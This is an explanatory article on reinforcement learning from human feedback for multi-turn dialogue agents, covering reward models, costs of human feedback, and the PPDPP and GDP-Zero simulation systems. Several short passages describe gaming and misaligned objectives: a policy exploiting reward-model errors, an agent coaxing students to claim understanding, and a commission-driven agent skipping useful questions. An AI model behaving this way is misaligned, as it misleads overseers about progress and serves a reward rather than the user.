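# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for goal-directed dialogue agents, and its simulation by generative AI

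## How RLHF works and what a conversational goal adds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. Companies use it to turn models that continue a text into assistants that follow instructions. A goal-directed dialogue agent is a program that converses to achieve an outcome, such as helping a student understand a theorem or planning a holiday that suits the traveller. The outcome becomes clear only at or near the end of the conversation, whereas RLHF usually relies on judgements of individual replies. Extending RLHF to whole conversations requires people to hold the conversations and people to judge them. Since 2023, researchers have tried using language models in both roles.

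### Learning from comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model in three steps, using the judgement of about 40 contractors. First, the contractors wrote examples of good replies, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, they ranked four to nine of the model's replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings. Finally, the language model wrote new replies, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring replies more probable. In reinforcement learning, the thing being trained is called a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model and an action is a reply.

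The contractors ranked replies because nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good one. To get from rankings to scores, RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two replies to it, r is the reward model's score and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

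Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the reply the person chose. If the model scored that reply one point higher than the other, the penalty is 0.31; if it scored it one point lower, the penalty is 1.31. The choices are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found only about 63% agreement between the researchers and their paid raters.

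The final step then maximises the average, over prompts and replies, of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where y is a reply that the policy writes to prompt x, π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives to that reply, π₀(y | x) is the probability the starting model gave to it, and β is a positive number that the developers choose. Averaged over the policy's replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero while the policy stays as it was. A reply that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start costs 2.3β.

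RLHF includes the KL penalty because the reward model is an estimate, and a policy trained hard against it will learn to exploit its errors. Bai and colleagues measured this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against one model and evaluated them with the other. The two scores agreed closely early in training, but the first later rose increasingly above the second, so part of the apparent progress came from exploiting errors specific to the first model. It is less clear how much the penalty helps. Bai and colleagues set its weight at 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without it.

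### One reply at a time

In the set-up of Ouyang and colleagues, the policy replies to a prompt, the reward model scores the reply, and the episode ends. They call this a bandit environment, after the slot machine, where each pull pays out or doesn't and doesn't affect the next. The calculation does not include anything the user might write afterwards.

Collecting judgements inside longer conversations does not by itself change this. Bai and colleagues had raters chat with the model over several turns and choose between two replies at each turn, making about four choices per conversation. But each choice became a separate comparison between two replies to the same transcript. According to *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), developers usually treat everything up to the last user message in such data as one long prompt and train only the final reply. The paper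 also identifies a problem known as covariate shift, in which the earlier turns came from some other model, so the policy trains on conversations unlike the ones it will produce. The policy therefore gets no training in using answers to its own questions.

The harm from a one-step objective is easiest to see with clarifying questions. A rater comparing a direct answer with a clarifying question has to guess how the user would have replied and what the model would have done with the reply. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that this is very hard without seeing the rest of the conversation. Their other example is a seller who opens with too high a price, which looks like a mistake in isolation but may be a sound first move in a negotiation.

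Choosing the best-scoring reply at each turn would be enough if raters could foresee the end of the conversation and scored each reply by the outcome it made likely. The case for multi-turn training therefore depends on how badly raters predict those outcomes. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that raters favour complete answers that presume too much. To test a remedy, they took ambiguous factual questions to which different people had given different right answers, and treated each answer as the one wanted by a separate user who read the question differently. When the model asked for clarification, a simulated user replied and the model then answered the question. They labelled as preferred whichever first reply got the most users the answer they wanted, and chose the direct answer in a tie. Across three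 small models, training on these labels improved F1, a measure of overlap between the answers given and the answers wanted, by 4 to 5% over training on ordinary labels.

That is a modest gain on a narrow task, since the answers were a few words long and GPT-4, which played the user in the tests, had the desired answer in advance. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) also found a gain on document editing. They compared rewards based only on the immediate reply with rewards that also counted one to three simulated later turns. Counting the later turns produced documents closer to the target and gave the user less text to read. Their explanation is that high scores on individual turns need not lead to a high score at the end. For example, an assistant can draft a good introduction and a good conclusion that do not belong in the same article.

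### Conversation as a sequence of decisions

The standard way to include the rest of the conversation in the objective is to model it as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent that acts repeatedly in a changing situation. In Gao and colleagues' version for dialogue, the state is the transcript so far, ending with the user's latest message, and the action is the agent's reply. How the user responds determines the transition, the rule by which one state leads to the next. The user and agent alternate turns, and the agent receives a reward for the whole conversation only when it ends.

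Training for dialogue differs from single-reply training because the user's response is uncertain. When a language model writes a reply word by word, each new word is added to the text, so the next state is certain once the word is chosen. In a dialogue, the user may answer the same question in many ways, or leave, and the policy has to do well on average across these possibilities.

The details vary between papers. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*, treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, and the user responds once the agent's message is complete. In *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a result such as a purchase or a resolved complaint can arrive with the customer's message. Lang and colleagues have the rater compare two finished conversations instead of using a numerical reward. In each version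 the feedback is goal-oriented, meaning that it measures the conversation's progress towards its goal, and the quality of any one reply matters only through its effect on that progress.

The quantity to maximise is the expected return:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the agent's first reply, r₂ the reward after its second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward is left, which is the one-step problem again. The value of a particular reply, known as its Q-value, is the return to expect if the agent gives that reply now and follows its policy for the rest of the conversation.

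The transcript doesn't include everything the user wants. Older research on spoken dialogue systems handled this with a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent keeps a probability for each state it might be in. *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management* (2013), for example, treats the user's current intention as a hidden variable and updates its probability after each utterance. The survey *Conversational Agents* (2022) notes that the number of possible states soon becomes too large to compute with. Hong and colleagues also use a hidden variable, which covers things like a traveller's budget and tastes, but they have the language model infer it from the transcript without listing the possibilities. For some goals, the hidden variable also changes over time. *Conversational Planning for Personal Plans* (Christakopoulou, Qu and colleagues,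 2025) considers fitness and learning plans that run for weeks or months, during which the user's needs shift.

### A travel agent in numbers

Hong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a travel agent that guesses an itinerary when it should first ask about the customer. An example with invented figures shows how the two objectives can lead to different replies. Suppose a user writes, "Plan me a long weekend in Portugal." Half of the users who ask this want beaches and half want to walk in the hills, and the agent cannot tell which this user wants. It can send a full beach itinerary at once or ask which the user would prefer.

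Raters who see only these two replies prefer the itinerary. The reward model scores the itinerary 1.5 and the question 0.5, and from this difference of 1 it predicts that 73% of raters would choose the itinerary. One-step training makes the agent more likely to reply with the itinerary.

Now the reward is 1 if the user accepts a plan and 0 otherwise. Beach lovers accept a beach plan 80% of the time and walkers 10% of the time, so guessing succeeds with 45 users in 100. If the agent asks first, suppose one user in ten loses patience and leaves. The other nine answer, get a plan that fits, and accept it 80% of the time, so asking succeeds with 72 in 100. That success comes one turn later, so a discount factor of 0.9 reduces its value from 0.72 to about 0.65.

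| First reply | Reward-model score | Plans accepted per 100 users | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach itinerary at once | 1.5 | 45 | 0.45 |
| Question first | 0.5 | 72 | 0.65 |

The multi-turn objective favours asking the question here, but if more than about 78% of users wanted beaches, guessing would be the better policy, and asking would waste most people's time. The advantage of asking also shrinks if users can correct a bad guess. If half of the disappointed walkers stay to complain and receive a second plan, the value of guessing rises to about 0.61. Whether to ask depends on how varied the users are and how they react, and a rater comparing two replies cannot see either of these.

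### Whose goal the reward measures

In this example the agent's goal and the user's goal coincide because the agent is rewarded when the user accepts a plan, but the mathematics doesn't require this. Suppose the reward is instead the agency's commission, which is €200 on a beach plan and €40 on a walking plan. Guessing "beach" then earns an average of €90 per user, while asking first earns about €86, even before discounting. The agent therefore earns more by skipping the question, and accepted plans fall from 72 in 100 to 45.

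The term "goal-directed" describes how an agent is trained, and the goal may serve the user or someone else. Wu and colleagues define their reward by the user's own goal, such as a finished document. Lang and colleagues include a simulated car dealer whose reward is the sale price, which the buyer wants to keep low. *Towards Human-centered Proactive Conversational Agents* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes negotiation systems that maximise one side's profit and recommendation systems that steer the conversation towards an item the seller picked.

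### Why researchers simulate the feedback

To learn that a question is worth 0.65 and a guess 0.45, the agent must complete many conversations with users who respond to what it wrote. As its policy changes, the conversations change too, so old transcripts become less informative. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Dialogue Action Tokens* that training with human feedback inside the conversation loop is not generally possible. Wu and colleagues call sampling several continuations with real people "costly and impractical".

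Language models had already replaced some of the people involved in single-reply training. Bai and colleagues trained their policies on 137,000 prompts from their human conversations and 369,000 written by a language model. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgments replace human labels. Simulating goal-directed dialogue requires more than either of these, because the artificial user has to keep responding and the artificial judge has to assess the outcome of the whole conversation.

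Deng and colleagues wrote in 2024 that human feedback on whether an agent has achieved a long-term goal is expensive, so researchers simulate it with generative AI to improve the agent's planning and anticipation. They gave this rationale in a single sentence, without cost figures, and cited two systems from 2023, PPDPP and GDP-Zero.

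## Why human feedback on long conversations costs so much

In single-reply RLHF, people do most of their work before the reinforcement learning starts, because the reward model can then score millions of new replies without them. A reward model for whole conversations could also replace the human judge, but a human user would still have to take part in each conversation. The agent's second message depends on the user's reply to the first, so somebody has to write that reply. Every rollout (a complete conversation that the current policy holds during training) therefore takes up a person's time.

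### Hours and wages

A thousand training conversations of ten minutes each take 167 hours, about a month's work for one person. Training a language model can require many more. For example, a training run might update the policy 200 times, using 64 tasks per update and eight separate conversations per task so that the algorithm can compare the agent's attempts. That makes 64 × 8 × 200 = 102,400 conversations, or about 17,000 hours. One person working 1,800 hours a year would need more than nine years.

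The figures are invented, but their order of magnitude has long been familiar in the field. In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues (2011) estimated that conventional algorithms need around 100,000 dialogues to train a system that keeps track of several possible user intentions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) still justifies simulating users on the grounds that reinforcement learning takes many trial conversations and each one needs a user.

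Wages for this kind of work vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates in early December 2026, with typical pay between $35 and $150. Mercor, a recruiter for AI companies, offers generalists $50 to $60 in its listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*. Recruiters offer specialists more, advertising $170 for physicists and up to $400 for a civil rights attorney, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. OpenTrain AI's *Civil Rights Attorney, BigLaw* (2026) advertises such an attorney job at $140 to $400.

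| Hourly rate | 1,000 conversations | 102,400 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| $50 (median advertised rate) | $8,300 | $853,000 |
| $150 (top of the typical range) | $25,000 | $2.6 million |
| $400 (top rate for an attorney) | $67,000 | $6.8 million |

These sums cover only pay for the person who talks, in a single training run. They exclude the cost of the judge, the recruiter's fee and the waiting time between conversations. A developer who changes the reward and trains again pays the whole amount again. Crowdworkers without special qualifications would cost less, but even at $15 an hour the larger run comes to about $256,000.

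### Why old conversations lose their value

A developer who has paid for 100,000 conversations may be able to use them more than once, depending partly on the algorithm. *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing* (Uc-Cetina, Navarro-Guerrero et al., 2022) distinguishes on-policy algorithms, which learn from the actions of the policy they are improving, from off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. An off-policy algorithm can reuse old transcripts, but this gets harder as conversations get longer.

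One standard correction weights each old conversation by how much more or less likely the new policy would be to produce it. For a conversation with T agent replies, the weight is a product of T ratios:

w = [π_new(y₁ | x₁) / π_old(y₁ | x₁)] × … × [π_new(y_T | x_T) / π_old(y_T | x_T)]

Here x₁ is the transcript before the agent's first reply y₁, and so on up to the last reply. π_old and π_new give the probability of each reply under the old and new policies. The probabilities of the user's replies cancel because the same kinds of user respond in both cases. If the new policy is 20% more likely to give each of ten replies, the weight is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. If it is 20% less likely to give each one, the weight is about 0.11. The first conversation therefore counts nearly 60 times as much as the second, whereas with a single reply it would count 1.5 times as much. A few transcripts can dominate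 the average, which makes the estimate very noisy.

Weighting also cannot help with replies the old policy never gave. If the old travel agent never asked about budgets, no transcript shows how customers answer that question.

### One verdict, sometimes weeks late

Rating reply by reply gave Bai and colleagues about four comparisons per conversation. Judging the outcome gives only one verdict per conversation, and it doesn't identify which turn caused the success or failure. The measured success rate is also imprecise. If an agent's true success rate is 60%, a sample of 100 conversations could easily show anything from 50% to 70%. To reliably tell a 60% policy from a 65% one, a developer needs roughly 1,500 conversations with each, or 500 hours of talk. Comparing two finished conversations may be easier for judges, but each verdict then requires two conversations.

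Some outcomes aren't visible when the conversation ends. A student may follow a proof today and fail to reproduce it next week, and a customer may not regret a purchase until the bill arrives. Hiring more people doesn't remove this delay. In the larger run above, 512 people could hold all the conversations for one update at once, but if the developer had to wait a week for each set of results, 200 updates would take almost four years. The developer can instead reward something immediate, such as the student saying that the proof is now clear, but this risks training an agent to get students to say so whether or not they understand the proof.

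Following the same people over time is even harder. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* that real-world studies of proactive assistants are expensive and small, and rarely capture how a person's preferences change over several sessions. They simulated 1,000 users instead.

### Finding a judge, and a second opinion

Users can usually tell whether an agent was pleasant, and often whether it was useful, but someone who asked about employment law can't tell whether the advice was correct. Developers hire professionals for questions like this. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors sometimes receive hundreds of dollars an hour for helping to train AI. An attorney paid $400 an hour who spends five minutes on a transcript adds about $33 to its cost, while the conversation, with someone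 paid $50 an hour to play the client, cost about $8.

Judges also disagree, and the usual remedy is to pay for more of them. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee et al., 2023) used three raters for each item in its human evaluation and reported agreement of 0.6 to 0.7, on a scale where 1 means that everybody gives the same ranking. If each judge is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 84% of the time. Tripling the cost therefore raises accuracy by only nine percentage points, and by less if the judges share a bias.

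### Practising on people

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try replies whose effects it doesn't yet know. Some reinforcement learning algorithms do this by occasionally choosing an action at random, including actions that have already gone badly. Gašić and colleagues thought this unsuitable for real customers. Their system estimated the value of each possible action and how uncertain that estimate was, which together gave a distribution of likely values. It drew one random value from each action's distribution and took the action with the highest draw. The system therefore rarely chose actions known to be bad, but still tried promising ones it was uncertain about.

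This reduces the risk of bad actions but doesn't eliminate it, because the system still started by choosing at random. In one failed call, a person looking for a pub asked whether it allowed children and was given its phone number instead. That mistake wasted a few minutes of the caller's time. A similar mistake by an agent for people in distress could do serious harm, and paying the people who talk to it during training would not make up for it.

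Researchers often avoid the problem by hiring people to role-play. Deng and colleagues point out that emotional-support datasets can come from annotators acting out imagined problems, and warn that agents trained on invented needs may respond inappropriately to real ones. Role play protects vulnerable people, but it gives up part of the advantage that human data should have over simulated data.

### The price of a label

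Most published price comparisons concern judgements of short texts. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated the cost of judging which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better. Google Cloud's annotation service charged about $0.11 per 50 words, and a post with its two summaries averaged 304 words, so a human judgement cost $0.67. GPT-4 then cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written. Each AI judgement required running the model twice, with the summaries in opposite order, because language models tend to favour one position. Each run read 830 tokens and wrote 61, bringing the cost of the judgement to $0.06. The estimate excludes the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the model.

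Later figures show a wider gap. In *HRLAIF* (2024), three annotators cost ¥6.3 per pair of replies, while GPT-3.5 labelled nine replies to a prompt for ¥0.32. Only 56% of GPT-3.5's labels on mathematics were correct, but a more careful procedure raised this to 80% and cost ¥0.35. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts human preference data at $1 or more per item in 2026, and sometimes above $10, compared with less than $0.01 for AI feedback.

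All of these prices are for judging existing text, but for a goal-directed agent, producing the text is the larger expense. At the 2023 annotation rate, judging a ten-minute conversation of 1,000 words would cost about $2.20, while paying someone $50 an hour to take part in it would cost $8.33. If a language model played the user for ten turns, reading an average of 700 tokens and writing 65 each time, it would cost about $0.25 at GPT-4's 2023 prices. Over 102,400 conversations, the user's side would cost about $26,000 instead of $853,000. The agent's own computing costs would be the same in both cases.

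### Systems that learned from live callers

Before language models could play the user convincingly, Gašić and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tried to make a dialogue system learn fast enough to be trained with real people. They built a telephone service for finding restaurants, pubs and bars, and recruited callers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each caller was given a task, such as finding a pub that has a television and admits children, and pressed 1 for success or 0 for failure at the end of the call. After 680 calls, the system performed about as well as one trained with a simulated user. Simulated users took considerable work to build at that time.

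The policy could learn so quickly because it chose among only eleven basic actions, using a four-part summary of the situation, while other software handled the wording. The learning algorithm also assumed that similar situations have similar values, so each call provided information about many others. Gašić, Breslin and colleagues (2013), in *On-line policy optimisation of Bayesian spoken dialogue systems via human interaction*, acknowledged that the early live-learning studies had worked only with very few dimensions. A language model that composes its own replies has vastly more options to choose from.

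The group continued the first experiment to 2,960 calls from 252 people over 24 days, but the callers' ratings were unreliable. Callers rated 26% of their incomplete tasks as successes when the agent acted at random, 57% when it was in training, and 68% when it had been trained on a simulator. People found failure harder to recognise once the agent behaved sensibly. They may have been careless because the tasks were not their own, and somebody who needed a pub's postcode would probably notice its absence. Still, wrong ratings can seriously damage learning. In the group's simulations, giving the wrong reward 30% of the time hurt learning far more than misunderstanding the user's input did.

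Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, asked callers for fewer ratings. After each call, a reward model estimated the probability that the caller had succeeded. The system asked for ratings more often at first. After that, it asked only if this probability was between 15% and 85%, and otherwise trained on the model's prediction. It asked for about 150 ratings over 850 calls. During the last 350 calls, 91% of callers reported success, compared with 87% for a system that asked every caller for a rating and treated every answer as correct. Su and colleagues say their system did better because its reward model allowed for mistaken ratings.

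Skipping four ratings in five saved only a few seconds per call, while each call lasted minutes and all 850 still needed a caller. The reward model also recognised only about half of the calls that users considered failures, and it relied on a representation of dialogue that the group had trained on 8,565 earlier conversations with paid users.

### A company with live traffic

A company with a popular product already has people talking to its agent without pay. *Using reinforcement learning for dynamic planning in open-ended conversations* (Cohen and Boutilier, 2023) describes how Google tested a new policy for its voice assistant with such users, in conversations about animals. A conversation began when a user asked a question such as what a lion sounds like. At each turn, several sources proposed facts, sounds, quizzes or questions, and the policy chose which to include in the reply.

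Google trained the policy on conversations that paid crowdworkers had rated. Because these conversations came from a different policy, the developers used an off-policy algorithm. They then tested the new version of the assistant on a small, random share of real users, while others kept the standard one.

With the new policy, conversations became 30% longer. Explicit positive feedback, such as "Thank you, Google", rose by 32%, and negative feedback, such as "Stop", fell by 18%, though neither figure measures how much people learned. Longer conversations give people more occasions for both kinds of feedback, so length may partly explain the rise in positive feedback but can't explain the fall in negative feedback.

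Queries containing explicit feedback were also an order of magnitude rarer than other queries. If one conversation in ten contained such feedback, collecting the 102,400 verdicts of the earlier example would take about a million conversations. Few organisations have that many, and a university group or a new company usually has no live users to assign at random. Google also had safeguards that an agent writing its own medical or legal advice lacks: a working assistant to fall back on, a topic where mistakes do little harm, and a policy that could choose only among items taken from reputable sources.

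Past conversations are easier to train on than live ones. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that models improved when researchers trained them on real users' conversations, including the users' comments on the replies. The researchers used a fixed set of conversations, and they left for future work the continual training of a deployed model on conversations with its own users.

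## Two early systems that replaced the human with a language model

A developer without live users can have a language model write the user's turns. Two systems from 2023, PPDPP and GDP-Zero, did this by prompting GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Both also used GPT-3.5 to judge how the conversation was going. PPDPP used simulated conversations to train a dialogue policy in advance, while GDP-Zero skipped training and simulated ways the conversation could continue before every reply.

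GPT-3.5 is obsolete, so success rates from 2023 are a poor guide to what an agent could do with a current model. But researchers in 2026 still build on the designs and write about the same weaknesses.

### A small network chooses the strategy

In *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted to improve agents that run on commercial models, whose weights outsiders can't change. They left the large model unchanged and trained a much smaller network to choose a strategy for each reply. They named it PPDPP, for Plug-and-Play Dialogue Policy Planner, because a developer can swap in a different planner for each task.

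They tried three tasks, each based on an existing collection of human conversations. In emotional support, the agent is a therapist and the user a patient with a problem such as a job crisis. In tutoring, the agent helps a student translate an English sentence into Italian without giving away the answer. In bargaining, the agent is a buyer who wants a low price from a seller who wants a high one. Each collection comes with a list of strategies: eight for emotional support, five for tutoring and eleven for bargaining.

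The planner is RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model with about 355 million parameters. It reads the transcript and gives each strategy on the list a probability. Deng and colleagues first trained it to imitate the strategies in the human conversations. For reinforcement learning they kept only the background of each case, such as the patient's problem, and simulated a new conversation about it. One exchange, meaning a message from each side, takes four steps:

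1. The planner picks a strategy, such as "Reflection of feelings".
2. The program looks up a fixed instruction for that strategy, here to acknowledge the patient's feelings, and adds it to the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that plays the therapist. The model writes one short sentence.
3. Another GPT-3.5 plays the patient and replies. Its prompt describes the patient's emotion and the kind of problem, but not the therapist's strategy.
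4. A third GPT-3.5 reads the transcript and answers a multiple-choice question about progress ten times. The program converts the answers to scores and averages them.

| Emotional support | Tutoring | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The patient feels worse | The translation is wrong | −1.0 |
| The patient feels the same | The student did not try | −0.5 |
| The patient feels better | Part of the translation is right | 0.5 |
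| The issue is solved | The whole translation is right | 1.0 |

The rater answers ten times because Deng and colleagues sample its answers with some randomness, which makes a single answer noisy. The conversation ends and counts as a success once the average reaches 0.5 for emotional support or 1.0 for tutoring. It counts as a failure if eight exchanges pass first. In bargaining, the rater decides whether the two sides have a deal and reads the price from the transcript.

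### One conversation in numbers

The reward is −0.1 for every exchange except the last, where it is the final average. The penalty is meant to encourage short conversations. The return for an exchange is the sum of the rewards from that exchange onwards. In the following example, the strategies and scores come from Deng and colleagues, and the rater's answers are invented.

| Exchange | Strategy | Rater's ten answers | Average | Reward | Return |
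|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question | 7 same, 3 better | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Reflection of feelings | 2 same, 8 better | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Providing suggestions | 6 better, 4 solved | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The rater's average rose from −0.2 to 0.3 in the second exchange, but the planner received no reward for this because, until the conversation ends, the program uses the average only to decide whether to continue.

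Because the penalty adds up, the opening question would have had a return of zero if the patient had taken all eight exchanges to reach 0.7. With a final average of 0.6, the return would have been −0.1, and training would have made the question slightly rarer even though the patient ended up feeling better.

Success in emotional support also doesn't require a solved problem, since ten answers of "feels better" average exactly 0.5, which is the threshold. Deng and colleagues say in their main text that an average equal to the threshold is enough, but in an appendix they say the average must exceed it, which would require at least one of the ten answers to be "solved". For tutoring, only the main text can be right, since the threshold is 1.0 and no average can exceed that.

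To learn from the returns, the planner uses a policy gradient, one of the oldest methods in reinforcement learning. Its standard form is:

θ ← θ + α · Σₜ Rₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

θ is the planner's adjustable parameters, α is the step size, sₜ is the transcript at exchange t, aₜ is the strategy the planner chose and Rₜ is the discounted return from that exchange onwards. Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇ log π makes the chosen strategy more probable. Each update moves them along this gradient in proportion to the return, so a negative return makes the strategy less probable. In the example, training makes all three strategies more likely in similar situations, and the suggestion slightly more so than the question.

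Deng and colleagues print the equation with a minus sign instead of the plus, which would make successful strategies rarer. This is presumably a mistake, since success rose during training. Their discount also shrinks the earliest rewards most, whereas the standard form shrinks the latest most. The difference is negligible here, because a discount factor of 0.999 changes each reward by less than 1% over eight exchanges.

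Training took only 1,000 simulated conversations, few enough that people could have held them instead. The number is low because, as with the Cambridge telephone system, the list of actions is short. Human ratings would have been harder to collect, since the method requires ten after every exchange, or up to 80,000 in all.

### Results on the three tasks

Deng and colleagues tested the planner on cases it had not seen in training.

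| | GPT-3.5 with no planner | Planner without RL | Planner with RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support, success rate | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Tutoring, success rate | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Bargaining, deals reached | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Bargaining, profit ratio | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

Reinforcement learning raised the number of successes from 95 to 110 in the 130 emotional-support test cases, and from 90 to 95 in the 113 tutoring cases. The tutoring difference could easily be due to chance. In emotional support, imitating human therapists did worse than using no planner. Deng and colleagues suggest that emotional problems vary too much for imitation to work well, whereas the tutoring exercises all have the same grammatical structure.

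The profit ratio measures how far the price moved from the seller's target toward the buyer's. If a seller lists a mattress at $150 and the buyer hopes to get it for $135, a deal at $140 gives 10/15, or 0.67. No deal counts as zero. The planner with reinforcement learning bargained harder, which lost it ten deals out of 188, but it earned more overall. Its ratio per completed deal therefore rose more steeply than the average that includes failed negotiations, from about 0.34 to 0.55. On the mattress, that would lower the price from about $145 to about $142.

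The human conversations were almost unnecessary. A planner that skipped imitation and learned only from simulated conversations reached success rates of 0.84 in emotional support and 0.82 in tutoring, and a profit ratio of 0.34. When Deng and colleagues computed the reward from a single verdict instead of averaging ten, the profit ratio fell to 0.26 and tutoring success to 0.80, which is no better than without reinforcement learning. Emotional support lost only two successes.

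The planner also helped when other models wrote the agent's replies. Deng and colleagues repeated the training with the open models Vicuna and LLaMA2-Chat as the agent, and performance generally rose during training. The simulated user and the rater were still GPT-3.5.

### What the tests could not detect

The simulated user and simulated rater that trained the planner also tested it. Because the test cases were new, the results show that the planner can handle problems it hasn't met, but not that it can handle people. A planner that had learned which strategies lead GPT-3.5 to answer "feels better" too readily would score well in both training and testing.

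Deng and colleagues checked both simulated parts against human judgement, using 50 simulated conversations from each task. They compared the rater's answers with human labels and computed F1, which combines how often a label was right with how many of the true cases the rater found. GPT-3.5 scored 93.4 out of 100 in emotional support and 94.6 in tutoring. For bargaining, they report 97.3 in one place and 93.7 in another. Vicuna and LLaMA2-Chat scored only 74 and 71 in tutoring, which Deng and colleagues attribute to too little Italian in the models' training. As with any simulated rater, it is unclear how far this agreement holds when an agent is trained against it.

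Two annotators compared the simulated user's messages with the ones people had written in the original conversations. In multi-turn conversations, they judged GPT-3.5 more natural in 36% of comparisons and the human in 18%, with the rest tied. They judged GPT-3.5 more "useful", meaning consistent with the role description, in 33% and the human in 27%.

Those figures support the claim that the messages read well. But a training environment needs a simulated patient that calms down after the same replies as a real patient would, and fluent messages are weak evidence of that. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) makes the related criticism that a prompt of this kind mainly fixes the user's identity, the task and the starting conditions, and leaves the user's later reactions largely open. It also objects to the fixed list of strategies, which lets PPDPP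 learn when to make a suggestion but not how to make better ones.

People also judged the finished agent, although they did not talk to it. Three annotators read 100 conversations from the emotional-support and bargaining tasks and compared PPDPP's replies with those of three systems that rely on prompting alone. Overall, they preferred PPDPP to each of the three. It lost only on comforting the patient, where Ask-an-Expert beat it by 27% to 14%. Ask-an-Expert has an additional language model work out how the patient feels, why, and what the therapist should do. The annotators still preferred PPDPP's suggestions to Ask-an-Expert's by 52% to 12%, and its replies overall by 34% to 24%.

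Deng and colleagues explain that Ask-an-Expert mostly recommends empathy, and argue that a therapist should also try to solve the problem. That view is reasonable, but it is also built into the reward, which gives its top score for a solved issue and subtracts 0.1 for each exchange before that. Someone in distress might weigh comfort and advice differently from an annotator reading a transcript. The comparison also left out the planner without reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much of the preference came from the simulated feedback.

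### Searching before each reply

*Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) addresses a task where imitation had failed. The task comes from PersuasionForGood, a collection of 300 conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to the charity Save the Children. Yu, Chen and Yu trained classifiers to predict the persuader's next strategy, and the best reached 18 to 25% accuracy. Persuaders differ in which strategy they use next, and nobody knows which choice was right.

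Their system, GDP-Zero (Goal-oriented Dialogue Planning with Zero training), is therefore not trained on these conversations and uses only one example from them in its prompts. Before each reply, it explores how the conversation might continue using Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The agent has seven strategies, such as making an emotional appeal, making a logical appeal or asking for a donation. There are 7³ = 343 possible sequences of strategies for just three replies, but the search can run a few dozen simulations at most, so it has to focus on the promising sequences.

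A simulation starts with selection. From the current point in the conversation, the search follows the strategy with the highest score, then does the same at the next point, until it reaches a sequence it has not yet evaluated. The usual form of the score is:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the simulations that chose strategy a at point s, and N(s, a) is the number of those simulations. N(s) is the total across all strategies at s, P(a | s) is a prior estimate of how suitable the strategy is, and c, which Yu and colleagues set to 1, controls how much the search explores. The last term is large for strategies the search has rarely tried and shrinks each time it tries them.

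An invented example shows the effect after nine simulations:

| Strategy | Simulations | Average value | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional appeal | 5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Logical appeal | 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Credibility appeal | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

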